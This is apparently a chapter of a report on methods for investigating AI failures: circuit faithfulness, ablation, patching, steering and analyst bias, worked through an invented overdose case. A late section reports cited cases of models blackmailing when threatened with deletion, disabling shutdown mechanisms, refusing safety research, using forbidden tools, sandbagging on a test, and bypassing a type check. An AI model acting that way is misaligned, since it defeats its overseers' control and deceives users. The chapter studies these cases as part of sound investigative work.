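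Faithfulness is not a true percentage, because a circuit can score above 1 when the parts of the model left out of it were working against the output. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits that handle ambiguous sentences, and 3.48 for another. An expert who reported these scores as the percentage of behaviour explained would be misusing them.

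### Why rare outputs may need more of the network

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model is needed to reproduce its predictions. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia. They treated each model as a network of connections between tokens and layers. For a 100-token input, a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has about 5 million such connections. Their software worked backwards from the final output, repeatedly adding the connection that made the largest relative contribution to its target, up to a fixed limit. They then deleted all the other connections and compared the reduced network's predictions with the full model's.

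A subgraph with about 0.1% of the connections was enough to recover the most likely next token. With about 1%, the subgraph recovered 40% to 60% of the total probability, and recovering more took roughly ten times as many connections. The most likely token therefore depends mainly on a small part of the network, while the rest of the distribution depends on much more of it. Subgraphs also had to be larger when the model was less certain or its most likely token was a rarer word, though the correlations were modest.

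Rare harmful outputs could be harder to trace for this reason, but the study did not test them. Its measure of error, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for every token. In the original dosage example, the model gives "0" a probability of 95.3% and "5" a probability of 4.7%. A subgraph that gave "0" 100% would have an error of only

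½ × (0.047 + 0.047) = 0.047,

even though it could never produce the overdose. It would also meet the study's most demanding target, which was to recover the top 90% of the probability.

A small circuit that reproduces the assistant's usual answer may therefore provide no evidence about its occasional dangerous one. An investigator should instead check whether the circuit preserves the difference between the logits for "5" and "0". For the model that outputs the overdose 95% of the time, a small circuit is more likely to include the fault, because the overdose is its usual answer.

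Kervadec and colleagues chose connections by the size of their contributions, without testing each one's causal effect. A better method might find smaller subgraphs, so the paper's figures are upper limits on the size needed. Deleting connections outright can also put a model into states that never occur in normal use.

### Several contributing factors

Accident investigators rarely have to reduce an event to one cause. In its report on the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the captain's wrong response to a stall warning as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including the crew's failure to monitor the airspeed and the airline's inadequate procedures for choosing a speed in icing conditions. The board didn't assign percentages to them, and didn't need to, because someone could fix each one.

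An AI investigator can do the same by listing the wrong leaflet and the habit of carrying numbers across as separate factors, each with the test that supports it. Unlike the factors in an air crash, which usually have names, a large share of a model's computation may be unnamed, so the report has to describe that share as well.

### Stating the unexplained share

Shi and colleagues warn that researchers use "unexplained" for quantities that measure different things. The following three, for example, cannot be converted into one another. For an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the word meant up to 35% of the variance in the activations. For the 18-layer model's attribution graphs, it meant the 39% of path influence that ran through error nodes. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it could mean the roughly three quarters of attempted prompts on which the researchers felt the graph did not give them satisfying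 insight.

A reasonable rule is to state what the percentage is a share of, which output it concerns and what the comparison was, and to count everything without a tested label as unexplained. For the dosage graph, whose numbers are invented, the statement could be:

- Labelled features carry 22% of the traced influence on the difference between the logits for "5" and "0", and 78% is unexplained.
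- Of the unexplained part, 42 points come from error nodes, half of them on the leaflet's tokens. The other 36 points pass through features that the analyst did not label or that pruning removed.
- The graph does not show why the model attended to one document over another.

The 78% is a reason to doubt any conclusion that the missing part could reverse, but it is not the probability that the explanation is wrong.

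A second measure should accompany the first, because a single score can lead to the wrong choice of circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method, and tested which behaved better on new examples. A standard faithfulness score rated the worse circuit as more faithful in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Reporting the raw logits for the full model, the circuit and the baseline would also let another expert recalculate the score.

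### Whether a partial mechanism is useful

Researchers who defend partial explanations can point to repairs that worked, such as the one Marks and colleagues made to their profession classifier. The same procedure on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 18% to only 50%, but retraining the classifier afterwards brought it to 93%. A partial graph can also help people choose what to test. In a preliminary 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, a language model had to pick which of several similar-looking features would steer an output. It ranked the right one higher when it could see the features' connections to later ones, improving its average score from 0.457 to 0.381 (0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but it was still far from reliable.

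An investigator usually has to rule causes out as well as find them. A repair can succeed while another cause remains. The sentence-agreement circuit looked to a reader like a complete mechanism even though it preserved only a fifth of the behaviour. A second path, or a cause inside the error nodes, could matter as much as the one in the diagram.

Each side is right about a different claim. If changing the "number in the prescription" feature in the original model reliably changes the dose, that feature affects the dose, even if much of the computation remains unexplained. The claim that the leaflet played no part is much weaker, because there are error nodes on the leaflet's tokens. The investigator can test it by deleting the leaflet from the prompt and counting the overdoses, both with the prescription path intact and with it disabled, in case either path alone is enough to cause an overdose.

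## Testing an explanation by intervention

Deleting the leaflet from the prompt shows whether it affected the dose, but not which part of the model carried the effect. To find that part, the investigator has to rerun the original model, change an activation partway through and see how the answer shifts. Researchers do this by ablation, activation patching or steering. Patching gives the strongest evidence about what happened in a particular run, and steering the weakest. For all three, researchers usually measure the difference between two logits, here the logit for "5" minus the logit for "0". The numbers for the dosage case are again invented.

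### Ablation

Ablation replaces an activation, or one feature or neuron within it, with a value that carries no information about the prompt. If the logit difference changes, the replaced component affected the answer on that prompt.

The result can depend on the value that replaces the activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 10 on every dosing prompt and was 10.4 on the patient's. Suppose also that each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit for "5". Setting the activation to zero lowers that logit by 5.2, so the neuron looks like a main cause of the overdose. Setting it to its average over dosing prompts lowers the logit by only 0.2, because the neuron does almost the same thing when the model gives the right dose. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning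 for an activation. But the average preserves any effect the neuron has on all dosing prompts, so this test would miss a fault common to them.

Like deleting connections, ablation can push a model into a state that no real text produces. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents software for studying the models that score AI answers, describes zero ablation as off-distribution by construction. In the patient's run, the logit for "0" was 3.0 higher than the logit for "5". If an ablation broke the model and left both logits near 2, the difference would vanish and the overdose rate would rise from 5% to 50%. The investigator might wrongly conclude that the component had been protecting patients. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logit of each answer as well as the difference.

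If ablating a component does not change the failure, that is weak evidence that the component played no part in it, because a backup component may take over. In a 2023 experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, backups made up for about 70% of the ablated component's contribution.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, the investigator writes a harmless prompt that differs from the patient's in one respect, such as a leaflet that gives the right strength of 10 mg per mL, and runs the model on both prompts. The investigator then copies one activation from the harmless run into the harmful one. The prompts should have the same number of tokens so that each activation has a counterpart.

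With *z* for the logit of "5" minus the logit of "0", the normalised patching effect is

E = (z_patched − z_harmful) / (z_harmless − z_harmful).

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it did as much as swapping the whole prompt. Suppose the investigator patches a middle-layer activation at the leaflet's strength:

| Run | Logit for "5" | Logit for "0" | z | Overdoses per 1,000 runs |
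|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (wrong leaflet) | 3.0 | 6.0 | −3.0 | 47 |
| Harmless (right leaflet) | 2.0 | 7.0 | −5.0 | 7 |
| Harmful, with the activation patched | 2.2 | 6.7 | −4.5 | 11 |

E = (−4.5 + 3.0) / (−5.0 + 3.0) = 0.75.

About three quarters of the leaflet's effect therefore passes through this activation. The same calculation on the overdose rates gives about nine tenths, so investigators have to report which measure they used. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components mostly add to logits, while the same addition to a logit can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

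The investigator can also test the patch using the random numbers recorded for this patient. Those numbers favoured "5" by 3.6, so the software output "5" if *z* was above −3.6. The patch lowers *z* to −4.5, so the software would have output "0" instead. Lowering *z* by just over 0.3 would have been enough to change the output.

A large effect doesn't always locate a cause. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that patching the last layer's output at the last token always gives an effect of exactly 1, because the logits depend on nothing else. More generally, the effect of a patch in a late layer includes the effects of everything earlier. An investigator can test a single edge in an attribution graph with path patching, which lets the changed value reach only one chosen target.

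Copying an activation from the harmless run into the harmful one is a form of noising, and tests whether the overdose needed the activation that was replaced. Copying from the harmful run into the harmless one is denoising, and tests whether the copied activation is enough to produce the overdose. The two tests can give different results when the model has redundant paths. Joshi and colleagues point out that even when both succeed, the investigator has found a mechanism that can produce the behaviour but has not ruled out others.

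A null result applies only to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts contain the same "5 mg" prescription, so a component that copies the 5 without converting it from milligrams would show no effect even if it caused most of the overdoses. Testing that explanation requires a second pair of prompts with different prescriptions and the same leaflet.

### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction *d* to an activation *a* at some strength α, giving *a* + α*d*, and the investigator measures how the output changes with α. A positive result shows that the direction can control the dose, but not that the model used it. The direction may mix several concepts or be one of many that would have the same effect. Steering strongly enough towards "large number" would probably make any model produce an overdose, even one that had never made this error.

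A null result is also hard to interpret, because the investigator may have chosen the wrong layer or steering strength. Steering is better for testing a possible repair than for establishing what happened to the patient.

### Patching a path the model did not use

Researchers often want to be more precise than a whole activation and patch only one direction within it. This can produce the expected change through a path that the model never used. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

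0 × (first) + 2 × (second) + 1 × (third) = *x*.

The third number carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output whatever its value. The second is dormant. It could affect the output, but it is 0 for every input. Now run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5:

| What is patched | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
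| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of that difference along the last direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this component changes the dormant second number because the disconnected number differs between the runs. The network then produces exactly the output the investigator hoped for, even though it never uses the second number on any real input.

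Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. In their prompts, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and the patches were meant to change the model's answer from "Mary" to "John". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. In one MLP layer, patching along the trained direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole layer increased that preference by 8%. When the researchers deleted the part of the direction that the layer's output weights discard, the effect fell to 13.5%, so most of it had come from a part that could not affect the output by itself.

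A direction trained on the residual stream passed the same check, with 140.7% before the deletion and 127.5% after, where 100% means that the two names are tied. The method can therefore find directions that the model uses. MLP layers are riskier because they typically discard many directions. In GPT-2 small, at least three quarters of the directions have no effect on the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these directions reflect how a network spreads information over many numbers, and they see no reason to expect the variation in a layer's activations to avoid the directions that its output weights discard. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only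 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit measure by arguing that several components may each contribute part of a signal.

Wu and colleagues also applied the deletion check to the toy network's third number, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the check would reject a good explanation. But the output is 1.8 only if the remaining part of the direction keeps its shortened length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, the output is 5. The misleading direction then also gives 5, because a network with one output has only one direction left after the deletion. The check therefore can't separate the good direction from the misleading one in the toy network.

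A finding about an accident concerns one run, and a path that carried no signal in that run can't have produced the overdose. Wu and colleagues want to know what structure a network contains, including dormant paths. An investigator therefore doesn't have to settle whether "illusion" is the right word.

Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest a simpler safeguard of comparing any trained direction with a patch of the whole activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the toy network, the misleading direction adds 4, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 subtracts 4, and the third number adds 4, for a total of 4. Patching the first two numbers together has no effect, which shows that the direction is misleading.

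On a movie-review task, a direction trained just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared across Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests when they changed only the training objective, from rewarding a bigger effect to matching the effect of the real input. If a trained direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, the investigator should suspect that the training caused the excess before concluding that the direction gives a cleaner explanation.

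An investigator also needs to check the edited states. No input to the toy network produces (3, 2, 1), but none produces (5, 0, 1) either, so even an ordinary patch can create an impossible combination. Investigators can't avoid this entirely, but recording how the activation varies over many ordinary prompts would show how far outside the usual range an edit lies.

### Features that changed and features that mattered

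An SAE may have millions of features, too many for an investigator to test individually. If the developer still has a version of the model from before the fault, one shortcut is to test the features whose activity changed most. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, compared this shortcut with a more direct estimate of causal effect.

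They started with a model that OpenAI had trained to give inaccurate health information and that had become harmful on other subjects too. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one harmful and one acceptable, to the same prompts. For each feature they estimated how much less likely an answer would become if they replaced the feature's part of the activation with its average. Running the model again for every feature would have cost too much, so they used the approximation

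effect ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d),

where *d* is the feature's direction, *a* the activation, *ā* the average activation, and *g* the gradient, which measures how a small change in the activation would change the loss (the negative log-probability of the answer). They ranked features by how much more they supported the harmful answer than the acceptable one. A second list ranked features by how much their activity differed between the harmful model and a well-behaved one. Then they steered with the top 100 from each list and had GPT-5 grade the results.

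The list based on estimated effects contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from harmful answers, and its features had a larger average effect. The same was true for a model that too readily endorsed users' beliefs, using 148 pairs. One feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first on the estimated-effect list in both cases. Steering with it increased harmful behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

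The lists differ because the formula multiplies a feature's change in activity by how much each unit of activity changes the loss. Suppose training on health answers raises a "medical vocabulary" feature by 4.0, and each unit changes the loss by 0.01, for an effect of 0.04. Another feature rises by only 0.5, but each unit changes the loss by 0.6, for an effect of 0.30. The medical feature leads the list of changes, although the other feature has over seven times the effect. The lists also differ because one compares two models and the other compares two answers from the same model. The second comparison doesn't require an earlier version of the model.

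The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant while the feature's activation moves to its average, so the investigator should confirm the leading candidates by ablating them. The study's check was steering, which shows that a feature can produce the behaviour but is weaker evidence than ablation that it did so in a particular answer.

### When a correction fails

If an explanation is right, it seems that an investigator should be able to use it to fix the error. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave two models 400 cases, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous and 256 harmless. A doctor wrote half the cases, and the other half came from real messages about Medicaid patients. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, and Steerling-8B, a model built around 33,732 labelled medical concepts, flagged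 51. The researchers then tried to correct the misses.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise 20 hazard-related SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a "caught minus missed" direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
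| Qwen: add a "caught minus missed" direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the doctor-written cases. Basu and colleagues describe the layer-22 edit as activation patching, but it is steering as this report uses the term, because it adds an average direction instead of copying activations from a matched run. The layer-23 edit uses the same formula one layer later, so the study has closer to three distinct methods than four. A random direction did about as well as the layer-23 direction at strength 1 and much worse at strength 5. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing the random direction at strength 10.

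A probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge that it fails to act on, which is probably too strong. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the doctor-written half of the cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from the half made up of real messages. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would score about 0.83. The researchers' keyword search also missed many of Qwen's warnings. A better search raised the measured detection rate from 45% to 73%, so Qwen had detected some of the hazards that were counted as missed.

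The SAE result is the least informative. The researchers trained the SAE on only the 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, which is far from sparse. They attribute the complete lack of change to later layers compensating for the edit. A fault in the editing software would produce the same result, so an investigator who sees no change should first check that a huge edit has an effect.

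A failed correction usually shows little about whether a diagnosis was right. The edits in this study tried to push the model towards the average state of successful cases, and none removed a cause identified in a particular case. A repair can also fail when the diagnosis is correct, because a backup mechanism takes over or a single direction captures only part of the fault. Failure counts against a diagnosis when the investigator can show that the edit removed the supposed cause and that no other path replaced it. A successful correction can mislead too, since switching off random concepts corrected more errors than switching off the relevant ones.

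### Controls an investigator should require

The Steerling result shows why every edit needs a random comparison. An investigator could repeat the dosage edit with 200 random directions of the same size and report how many moved *z* as far. But most random directions in a large model have very little effect, so this test is easy to pass. A comparison with edits to other features that were active on the same prompt is stricter and more informative.

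The investigator also needs matched control prompts, like the correct-dose conversations used to check a detector. If "number in the prescription" is just as active in those, its activity alone can't explain why this conversation went wrong. The investigator should also test a trained direction, like a probe, on prompts that weren't used to train it. Wu and colleagues criticise one of Makelov and colleagues' experiments for training a direction on a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair.

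Before running the test, the investigator should write down the layer, the measure, the expected size of the effect and the result that would count against the explanation. This leaves less room to choose among measures afterwards. It is best to predict which new answer the intervention will make more likely. For example, the investigator can repeat the earlier test of changing the leaflet's strength to 2 mg per mL, this time by copying in an activation from a run with that leaflet. The logit for "2", the start of "2.5 mL", should rise only if the model follows the leaflet. Breaking the model could also lower the logit for "5", but it is unlikely to raise the logit for "2" in particular.

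Finally, the investigator should run the edited model on several hundred unrelated questions. An edit that stops the overdose by damaging the model's answers in general is poor evidence of what caused the overdose. On the dosage prompt itself, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of every possible next token before and after an edit. It would detect an edit that kept the difference between "5" and "0" the same but made "50" more likely than either.

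## Guarding against analyst choice and contextual bias

To test the dosage model, an investigator has to choose a layer, a measure, a matched prompt and a value to replace each ablated activation. A second competent investigator could make different choices throughout and defend each one. The choices hardly matter if both would reach the same explanation, but if the explanation depends on them, an investigator who knows that a patient took ten times the prescribed dose may drift towards the settings that give the most convincing account of an overdose.

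### How far the settings move the answer

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much an explanation changes when only the settings change. The study used circuit discovery, in which software searches a model for the connections that produce a behaviour, in this case GPT-2 small's choice of the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John.

Mahale varied seven settings: the formula that scores connections, the method of disabling a connection, the altered sentences used to disable it, the measure of success, the rule that sets the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software, and Mahale put the analysis plan on record before the main run.

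A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. The statement gave the part of the model where the circuit mainly lay (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). If *N* combinations of settings give a statement, and *n_c* of them give statement *c*, the share of pairs that disagree is

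F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

For example, if six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late ones, 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, and F is 53%.

The plan covered 18,480 combinations, but one scoring formula crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the size rule. The other 7,561 each produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of statements differed. The two most common were "early layers, distributed" (41.1% of the statements) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%), which are contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

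| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The measure of success | 59.4% |
| The circuit's size | 27.5% |
| The circuit's size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| The circuit's size, using random circuits instead | 42.3% |

The last row supports the method. Discovered circuits agreed with one another more than random circuits of the same size did, so they contain some information about the model. Their average overlap of 14% was also about 45 times the overlap expected by chance for circuits of typical size.

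Other researchers had found structurally different circuits that carried out the same computation, so some of the disagreement could still be harmless. Mahale tested this by checking whether the circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60% of sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right, so they were not interchangeable.

The headline figure probably overstates how often two working experts would disagree. A third of the circuits had only 10 of 32,491 possible edges, and the smallest circuits chose the right name only about half the time. A careful expert would not sign a statement based on one of those. Over half of the results that survived the size rule also came from a single measure of success, because the rule rejected almost none of that measure's circuits but 78% of those found with another. Two experts would probably also start from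 similar default settings. On the other hand, all the circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, so their agreement is uninformative.

The study covers one small model and one task in a single-author preprint, and a planned repeat on a second small model has not yet been run. It did not test attribution graphs, so it gives no disagreement rate for the dosage graph. The investigator could measure one using the method Mahale proposes, which is to list every setting that a competent analyst could defend, run all the combinations, and report the share that gives the most common statement. The loosest standard in the study required a share of 80%, and the analyses of GPT-2 small reached 41%.

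Suppose the dosage investigator runs 240 combinations of settings, and the prescription's path contributes most in 168 of them and the leaflet's in 72 (invented numbers). The leading explanation has 70% support, which would fail that standard. Even 95% support would not prove it right, because all the settings could share a flaw.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

An explanation is non-identifiable if the available evidence cannot distinguish it from rival explanations. Maxime Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is a general problem for research on the insides of models. They trained networks on simple logic functions, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively, and found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. They also found that many different descriptions of what a circuit's parts computed could fit the same circuit.

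The paper suggests that, despite its result, a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the available one lets people predict and control the model. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to stop the overdoses, but less reassuring for an investigator who has to tell a court whether the clinic's leaflet or the developer's model was responsible. Two explanations that predict the same doses could lead to different conclusions about blame.

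Later in 2025, Méloux and colleagues published *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the analysis tested thousands of points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, some points appeared to respond. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods have the same weakness when they give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and compare it with rival explanations.

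Unlike a dead fish, a network with random weights still transforms real text, so some structure in its activations comes from the text, and a method that reports this structure isn't necessarily broken. A method can also pass the random-weights control, as in the chess experiments described earlier, where SAEs did far better on trained models than on random ones. Passing rules out one alternative explanation but not the others that fit the trained model.

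### How the outcome selects the story

Mahale's figures show how easily an expectation can confirm itself. Suppose an analyst expects to find a fault in the late layers, tries the settings at random, and stops at the first result that fits. Late layers appeared in 43.6% of the statements, so the chance of finding at least one in three tries is

1 − (1 − 0.436)³ ≈ 82%.

An analyst who expected early layers, which appeared in 47.9%, would find them within three tries about 86% of the time. Neither analyst would have to be dishonest, because each setting is defensible and it is easy to blame a disappointing first result on the settings.

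A model's written reasoning can support several explanations at once, which makes selective quotation easier. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its largest client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model blew the whistle, for instance by adding its concerns to the email. Its reasoning mentioned ethics, the law and the investors' interests, so an analyst who expected any of these motives could have found a sentence to quote.

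Removing the ethical content from the files lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single edit, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. Ethics did not fully explain the behavior, though. The model raised the problem in 88% of runs when the email was going to the board and 11% when it was going to landlords, but in only 29% and 23% when it was going to a reporter or a regulator, who could act on the ethical concern. Changing Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first but lowered the rate after the researchers had removed several other motives, so an analyst who tested only that change would have wrongly ruled out the country as a factor.

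In the dosage case, the investigator knows about the tenfold error before opening the graph, so features about decimal points and milligrams look important and a feature about polite endings looks irrelevant. An investigator who had been told that the assistant was rude might read the same graph quite differently.

### What forensic scientists found about themselves

Contextual bias occurs when case information that an analysis does not need affects the analyst's judgement. Forensic scientists have studied it since the mid-2000s, partly because of a mistake by the FBI. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, three FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, and a court-appointed expert agreed. The Spanish police then matched the print to another man.

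Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used that case in an experiment published in 2006. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, but presented it as the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. They told the examiners to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One examiner still called the prints a match, three called them a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

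Five people is a very small sample, and the story was unusually strong. A second study that year, by Dror and Charlton, used everyday details, such as that the suspect had confessed. Six examiners changed 4 of 24 earlier decisions when given such details. That suggests a weaker effect, though 24 decisions are too few to estimate its size well.

Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) re-examined a mixed DNA sample from a gang-rape case in the US state of Georgia. The original analysts knew that another suspect had testified against one man, and they concluded that he could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without that context, to 17 analysts at another laboratory. Twelve excluded him, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts. The comparison wasn't randomised, so different laboratory habits might explain part of the gap.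 But the 17 also disagreed with each other on identical data, which is the problem Mahale measured in software.

Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko reviewed research on cognitive bias in forensic science in 2019. Information about the suspect or the crime influenced analysts in 9 of the 11 studies that tested it, and knowing an earlier analyst's decision influenced them in all four studies that tested that.

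The evidence about people who interpret AI models is much more limited. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they looked for the causes of two errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When participants could only inspect a ranked list of features, two trusted the explanations strongly, and one of them said this was because the explanations were consistent with the picture and the prediction. Once participants could turn features up or down, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded.

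Intervention did not remove every influence on participants' choices. Seven of the eight participants tried suppressing suspicious features and only two tried amplifying others, perhaps because the tool ranked features by their contribution to the wrong answer. One participant fixed the first error on the fourth attempt without recognising the fault or the feature responsible. The study does not measure contextual bias, because every participant saw the correct label. Nobody appears to have published an interpretability version of the fingerprint experiment, although it would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could give two groups the same attribution graph with different accounts of the harm and compare the labels they choose.

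### Ten alarming cases with less alarming explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which a closer look pointed to something other than a model's intent to do harm. Such intent is often the most tempting explanation when an AI system fails.

| What happened | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after testers planted defamatory articles about Anthropic in the real ones | It took the articles for an attack hidden in the text, which training had taught it to ignore |
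| Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research | In similar cases, a later Claude model may have taken the requests for attempts to trick it |
| Claude Mythos Preview used aggressive methods that users would not have approved | It was overzealous about finishing the users' tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when threatened with deletion | The rate was 18% without a line in the prompt about its ability to keep pursuing its goals |
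| Gemini 3.1 Pro took undesirable actions in tests | It often treated the tests as puzzles or as simulations without consequences |
| Models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism against instructions | They were confused about which instruction came first, and stopped when told |
| Gemini models took the very action that a test was meant to detect | They recognised the test and chose to take the action |
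| Gemini 3 Pro used forbidden tools when the permitted one was corrupted | It stopped when the instructions covered a broken tool |
| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the answers to a practice set into a prompt it was supposed to improve | It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was risking this |
| DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test | It often read a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to score low |

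The essay defines misalignment as knowingly acting against the user's intent, and a mistake as causing harm without realising it. Not all of its cases fit the second definition. An assistant so eager to finish a task that it ignores what users would want is still dangerous, and blackmail in 18% of runs also needs an explanation. The essay was written to show that alarming behaviour often has a benign cause, so its list of cases can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Contextual bias can also favour reassuring explanations, because developers investigated several of the cases themselves and may prefer to conclude that a model was confused rather than malicious.

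### Testing rival stories by their predictions

The essay's remedy is to work out what each explanation predicts and check whether it holds. In *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind it, researchers read the chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then edit the task to test them. Because nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, the paper relies on separate experiments that support the same explanation.

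In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model than the one that wrote to investors, had to add an automatic type check to a software library and commit its changes. The library already contained many type errors, which blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work."

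The shortcut looks like laziness, but the model might have thought it was not supposed to touch the old errors. If it was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often as the number of errors falls, and the rate did fall smoothly. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes advise against fixing the errors when asked about the situation in the third person, and it never did.

The researchers next asked whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. If it did, they expected it to hide the shortcut. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, including a narrow option that would leave out the shortcut. The model did not choose the narrow option more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment.

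They also warned that the second result could be wrong, because the model might have recognised a test, found the choice confusing or been unwilling to lie. A null result is stronger evidence when the test was more likely to catch a concealing model. As an invented example, suppose that before the test an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance the model is concealing something, and that a model concealing nothing would never fail. If the test would catch a concealing model 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 1%. If it would catch one only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 15%.

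The essay advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have strong reason to think the test would have worked. Taken alone, that advice is risky, because investigators who count successes in full and explain away failures will end up confirming their first explanation. They can guard against this by first running the test on a model known to have the fault, or on one prompted to behave as if it had, and recording how often the test detects it. That record sets how much a failed prediction counts, so investigators can't adjust it later.

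### A blind procedure for the dosage case

Forensic laboratories have developed ways to control what an analyst knows and when. One is sequential unmasking, in which the analyst records conclusions about the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample. Another is to give the full file to a case manager, who passes on to the analyst only what each test requires. An AI investigation could combine the two methods.

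| Stage | What the analysts receive | What they file before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, some practice conversations and a list of rival explanations | A fixed analysis plan, including what each explanation predicts |
| 2 | Sixty conversations in random order, each cut off after the dose | The explanation, if any, that the planned tests support for each one |
| 3 | The correct strength of every medicine | Which doses were wrong, and any new explanation, marked as new |
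| 4 | The patient's outcome and the clinic's and developer's accounts | The final report, showing every change since stage 2 |

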